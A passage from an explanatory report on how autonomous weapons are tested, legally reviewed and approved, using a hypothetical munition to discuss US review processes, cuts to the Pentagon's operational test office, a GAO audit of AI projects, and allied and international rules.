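Returning to an earlier version is often the fastest remedy. DoD tells testers to support going back to earlier versions or safer modes, and the Pentagon's new software instruction calls for ways to undo an update. But the munition's protection against intruders should make it refuse old software, even if the signature is genuine. The programme therefore needs a way to authorise one earlier version with a new signature, and should rehearse it before an emergency. The earlier version will also bring back any fault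 the update corrected. For example, if the munition went back to the model it had before retraining, it would attack fewer buses but more tractors.

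## Who approves the weapon and who checks the tests

For most autonomous weapons in the United States, three senior officials decide after the trials whether the evidence is good enough for soldiers to use the weapon. Lawyers carry out a separate review, and an independent office oversees the operational tests of programmes on its list.

### The senior review

Under Directive 3000.09, most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. Before fielding, the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment.

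At the first review there is no finished weapon to test, so the officials examine the design and the test plan. If the plan for the invented munition allowed only 300 searches to support requirement 2, which needs almost 3,000, they could send it back while it was still easy to correct. At the second review they examine the results. A useful file would give the rate of wrong attacks for each type of vehicle, the red team's success with each method, and a list of untested conditions. The officials could then approve the munition for use on farmland but not near towns.

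The directive gives no figure for "sufficient confidence", so the officials in effect set the standard through what they accept. It also exempts several kinds of weapon from their review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they target only objects such as missiles and drones
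- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, with the same limit on targets
- weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment

The hypothetical munition fits none of these exemptions because it searches for crewed vehicles in enemy territory. Patriot would probably fit the second, since it defends bases against missiles while an operator monitors it, yet it shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's testing requirements, but the three officials do not check whether they do.

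The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need. The testing clauses would still apply because they are in a separate part of the directive, but no senior reviewers would ask for the results.

Little is publicly known about how the department uses the review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* reports that, as of March 2019, no weapon had needed a review. In August 2023 a senior official said the department had begun applying the updated process but that the details were classified. That September, a spokesperson declined to comment on any particular weapon. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the reviewing officials have ever refused a weapon or sent one back for more tests.

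### The legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The United Kingdom, China and Russia are parties to the protocol. The United States never ratified it but reviews its weapons under its own policy. Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews.

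Lawyers first ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. A weapon is indiscriminate if nobody can direct it at a particular military target or limit its effects as the law requires. With a rifle, the reviewer can leave most questions about targets to the soldier who fires it. The invented munition makes part of that choice itself, so the reviewer needs to know how it behaves:

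| Legal question | What lawyers need from testers |
|---|---|
| Can soldiers direct it at a military target? | The rate of wrong attacks for each type of object, including ambulances, and in searches with no target |
| Can they limit its effects? | How far fragments travel, how far its position drifts, and what it does at minute 40 |
| Can they cancel an attack on the wrong target? | The share of aborts that arrive in time, with and without jamming |
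| Would it attack people who are surrendering? | Trials in which the vehicle's crew stand beside it with a white flag |

Testers may find that the munition cannot do what the last question requires, because it recognises vehicles but not people. Lawyers might then approve it only for attacks on vehicles that are actively threatening aircraft, where surrender is unlikely.

The law sets no permitted error rate, so meeting requirement 2 does not make the munition lawful. For each launch, commanders must also judge whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. One wrong attack in 1,000 searches would endanger more civilians beside a busy road than over empty fields. Testers can inform that judgement by supplying the error rate and the size of the blast.

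Lawyers also need to review the weapon again after important changes. Retraining can lower a model's overall error rate while making attacks on buses more likely, as in the earlier example. A lawyer who received only the overall figure would have no reason to reopen the review.

Article 36 applies to purchases, so a state that imports a weapon must carry out its own review. This is harder because the maker may refuse to hand over the test data. The buyer's best chance of getting the data is a contract that requires the maker to provide it.

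### Cuts at the operational test office

Programme managers and the companies that build a weapon want it to pass its tests, so DOT&E exists partly to give decision-makers a view from outside the programme. Congress created it in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed its tests, according to a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026). DOT&E's director reports to the secretary of defense and directly to Congress.

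On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military staff. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), cites an internal review that found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. He also ended the office's contractor support, although it could ask for some back after 60 days.

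Accounts of the office's earlier size differ. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. The figures for separate teams in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. The cyber team recovered most of its posts, going from 10 to 5 and back to 9, but the land warfare team, which would probably oversee a weapon like the invented munition, went from 19 to 4 and then only to 5.

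The number of programmes that the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. The drop overstates the loss of oversight, because some programmes had merged or ended. Staff told GAO that the office removed others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The watchdog group POGO reports in *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* that the Army's new rifle was among the programmes dropped from oversight.

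The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, some in fields they did not know well, and that weapons with undocumented shortfalls were now more likely to reach troops. They also lost access to test data for about two months when the support contract stopped. Breaking Defense reports a gap in electronic warfare expertise, which matters for any weapon that must withstand jamming.

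These warnings come largely from people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and they describe a risk rather than a known accident. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Still, the lack of a known accident is weak reassurance, because having fewer people look for faults would first reduce the number of faults recorded.

DOT&E gives the least attention to weapons developed through the "middle tier of acquisition", which lets programmes skip some of the usual steps to prototype and field weapons quickly. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that DOT&E received $10.6 million in fiscal year 2024 to oversee more of these programmes. By February 2026, its oversight list included 15 of roughly 110. Some staff feared that the armed services could use this route to avoid certain operational and live-fire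 tests. Programmes must test autonomous weapons whichever route they use, but DOT&E may not check how well they do it.

The public can also see less. In their letter of 12 August 2026, the members of Congress wrote that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. The failure counts for the Small Diameter Bomb II came from one of these reports, and without those counts outsiders would have known little more than that the programme had tested the bomb.

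In December 2025, GAO also recommended that testers help shape each programme's acquisition strategy from the start. According to GAO, the department agreed but had not changed its policies as of March 2026. Early involvement takes staff time, and the office now has less of it.

### The audit of ten AI projects

In February 2026 the department reported 378 uses of AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines whether the department is following its own guidance on responsible AI. The auditors selected ten projects in ten parts of the department and surveyed an official involved in each project. The projects included automatic target recognition and AI agents, but not all of them were weapons.

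The answers appear in an NPR report, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*:

- Six of the ten officials said that their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations.
- Four said that the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets of responsible AI.
- Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after fielding.

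The first figure is less bad than it seems, because teams that identified risks had at least looked for them, which may not be true of teams that found none. The director of the review pointed out that the six tenets, which come from a 2021 memo, are not a formal instruction. Some projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps towards following the tenets.

The three "don't know" answers are more troubling. Monitoring requires equipment that records and transmits the right data, and engineers have to build that equipment into the weapon before it is fielded.

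Ten projects are too few to show much about the other 368. Even if GAO had chosen them at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. GAO's figures also come from asking officials about their projects, not from testing the systems, so they reflect only what those officials knew and reported.

GAO's staffing findings do not depend on the survey. The office that oversees responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts in February 2026, and 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan were unfinished in April, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). A council where the department's organisations could share problems did not meet from late 2024 to August 2025. Officials from four of those organisations said more collaboration could have eased difficulties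 they had during that time.

GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and act on staffing. The department agreed to both, as ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing* reports, but had done neither by 22 October. Officials had already told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacant posts during the office's reorganisation.

### The pressure to field weapons faster

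In a January 2026 speech, Hegseth said the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". He applied similar reasoning to defences against drones in a memo of 28 September.

ExecutiveGov describes the memo's main changes. If tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, officials are to give interim or conditional approval while the longer paperwork continues. When another service or agency has cleared a component or accepted a test result, officials must use that evidence to speed up approval for commanders who face the same threat. A service may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change has created a new risk. Lawyers should finish a weapon review within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

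Commanders must also weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. An official who refuses a request must send a signed explanation to the counter-drone task force. In corrected counter-drone guidance dated 5 November, Hegseth told officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

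Reusing test results makes sense when the conditions match. If the Army has fired a counter-drone gun 300 times in the desert, the Navy would learn little by firing it another 300 times there. But if the Navy wants to use the gun in a harbour, it needs results that the Army's trials don't provide, because they didn't include gulls, ferries or radar reflections from water. An official in a hurry could still accept the old results, since the gun is the same and the drones may be too. Listing the tested conditions in the report makes that mistake easier to avoid.

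Counting delay as a risk is also reasonable, because waiting can get people killed. The danger is that refusing a request now brings paperwork and attention from superiors, which gives officials who have doubts a reason to approve it. Under the memo, however, a delivery counts as a success only if operators have the right training and can use the system lawfully and safely.

The memo covers only defences against drones, so it would not speed up the invented munition. Many of the weapons it covers would probably also be exempt from senior review, because they defend bases against drones under an operator's supervision.

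#### A command for autonomous warfare

Two days after the memo, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone work under one four-star headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability. The project's leaders planned to discuss the command's purchasing powers with Congress by the end of December and to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January.

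Creating a new unified command requires legislation, but the leaders wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. None of the milestones that Vincent lists concerns testing. If the command both buys drones and is responsible for how fast troops receive them, its own testers will face the pressures that led Congress to create DOT&E. Congress could reduce the problem by passing a law that puts the command's weapons on DOT&E's oversight list.

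#### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The targeting doctrine that the military approved in April 2026 anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a person monitors it. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the military expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing at it. The doctrine warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. Under the doctrine, commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war.

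When a person monitors the machine instead of starting each action, testers have to measure different things. If the operator is slow or distracted, the attack now goes ahead instead of not happening. A military that uses operators as monitors therefore needs evidence that they notice mistakes and stop them in time, as specified for the munition in requirement 6. The latest public edition of the doctrine dates from 2018, so outsiders can't check how the new one deals with this.

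### Is it better to field early?

People who favour faster approval point out that soldiers fight with existing weapons while they wait for a new one. If a battery would otherwise shell the whole area around an air-defence vehicle, a munition that makes a wrong attack once in 500 searches might kill fewer civilians than the shells do. Delaying the munition until its error rate falls to 1 in 1,000 would then lead to more deaths among both soldiers and civilians. Some targeting experts also hope that more automation will prevent mistakes, for example by checking a proposed target against public maps and flagging anomalies for a person to review.

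They can also argue that some weaknesses only show up in combat, because no test range reproduces a determined enemy with its own engineers. Excalibur shells reportedly lost most of their accuracy to jamming in Ukraine, despite having passed earlier tests. During a two-year approval process, the enemy may change its methods, leaving even excellent test evidence out of date.

The opposing case begins with rare failures, which a short test can miss. Suppose the munition has completed 300 searches without a wrong attack, and the remaining 2,700 would take three months. The first 300 support only a rate below about 1 in 100. If a force launches 500 munitions in those three months, that evidence is consistent with as many as five wrong attacks. At the same launch rate, munitions that just met requirement 2 would average one wrong attack every six months. Commanders might accept the higher rate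 in a desperate battle, but they should know which of the two rates their evidence supports.

The munitions share their software, so the wrong attacks might also happen all at once. An enemy who has found a weakness may save it for an important battle, and months of successful use before then would not reveal it.

Forces also learn from combat only if they keep records, so the case for fielding weapons quickly depends on the monitoring that three of GAO's ten officials could not confirm. A force that fields a weapon early and monitors it closely may learn faster than one that waits, but without monitoring it gives up the trials and learns little in return. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", which implies that good testing supports rapid fielding.

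The argument for early fielding is strongest for weapons whose mistakes do little harm, such as a gun that shoots at small drones over an empty airfield, and much weaker for a weapon that searches for vehicles on roads civilians use. An interim approval for the second kind of weapon could still be defensible if it expired on a set date, limited the weapon to tested conditions and required a record of every launch.

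### Rules in Britain and NATO

The British rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They bind the ministry and the armed forces and cover all defence AI, from office software to weapons. Parts of the organisation must name senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and gather evidence of safety throughout a system's life. A separate British policy rejects weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement".

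The American Directive 3000.09 covers weapons based on what they do, with or without AI, while Britain's JSP 936 covers systems that contain AI. A simple weapon like the Harpy would need close attention under the directive but might fall outside JSP 936. JSP 936 clearly covers software that only recommends targets, but people still argue about whether the directive does. British weapons also go through an Article 36 review, whether or not they use AI.

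NATO members adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. Under the reliability principle, each application should have a well-defined use, and members should test its safety, security and robustness for that use throughout its life. In 2024 the alliance added a plan for a shared AI testing network. But NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each country decides what evidence is enough. An ally that passed the hypothetical munition after 300 searches and one that demanded 3,000 could both claim to follow the principles.

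### What China and Russia have published

China and Russia have published positions on autonomous weapons but no test rules as detailed as the American ones. In a 2022 paper for talks at the United Nations, China proposed to ban "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as those that are lethal, involve no person at any stage of their use, cannot be stopped once they start, are indiscriminate, and learn in ways that go beyond what people expect. A weapon with all five features would be hard to justify. The invented munition would not be banned, because its crew choose the search box and it stops after 40 minutes.

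Russia holds that existing law is sufficient and opposes a new binding treaty. It accepts that people should control autonomous weapons, and suggests doing so by limiting their targets, time and area of operation. The American directive contains similar limits. Neither country has published figures showing how well its weapons stay within them.

### International commitments

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. States that endorse it commit to appropriate and rigorous testing of military AI within its defined uses and throughout its life. If a system keeps learning, they should monitor it to check that critical safety features have not degraded. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The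 declaration is not legally binding, sets no pass marks and does not require anyone to publish results.

A United Nations group of government experts has discussed lethal autonomous weapons since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 2019 guiding principles call for legal reviews, risk assessment during design and testing, and safeguards against hacking and false data. The group's latest mandate was to work out the elements of a possible agreement, and it was due to report to the convention's review conference in November 2026.

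The group decides by consensus, so one government can block a text that nearly all the others support. The General Assembly can vote, but its resolutions do not bind states. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3 for a resolution calling for further talks, with Russia among those against. Even if governments agreed on a treaty, they would need some way to tell whether others had tested their weapons as promised.

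### Why one state can hardly check another's tests

Inspectors can count missiles and measure launchers, but a weapon's behaviour depends on its software. A drone that needs its crew's approval before each attack may look exactly like one that does not, and an army can change one into the other with a software update after the inspectors leave.

Suppose a government invites foreign inspectors to watch 50 flights of the invented munition, and the munition makes no wrong attacks. The inspectors could conclude only that its rate of wrong attacks was below about 6 per cent in the conditions they saw. The host would have chosen the hills, traffic and weather, and might have supplied a munition with special software.

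Full test records would be more informative, but few governments would hand them over. An enemy could work out which net to buy from a table of how often the munition misses its target under each kind. It could also work out how powerful a jammer to build from the level of jamming at which the munition's link fails. Better tests produce results that are more useful to an opponent, so even an honest government has good reason to keep the results secret.

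Digital fingerprints could help a little. A government could lodge the fingerprint of its tested software with a neutral body, and inspectors could later compare it with that of the software in a munition taken from a depot. A match would show that the two copies were identical, provided the inspectors could trust the equipment that read them. It would not show that the tests were any good, or that the army would use the same version in wartime.

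States can exchange test methods more easily than results. Two rivals could agree on how to count a wrong attack or what a lost-link trial should include without revealing how their own weapons performed. Allies can also run joint trials, because they have less to fear from sharing results.
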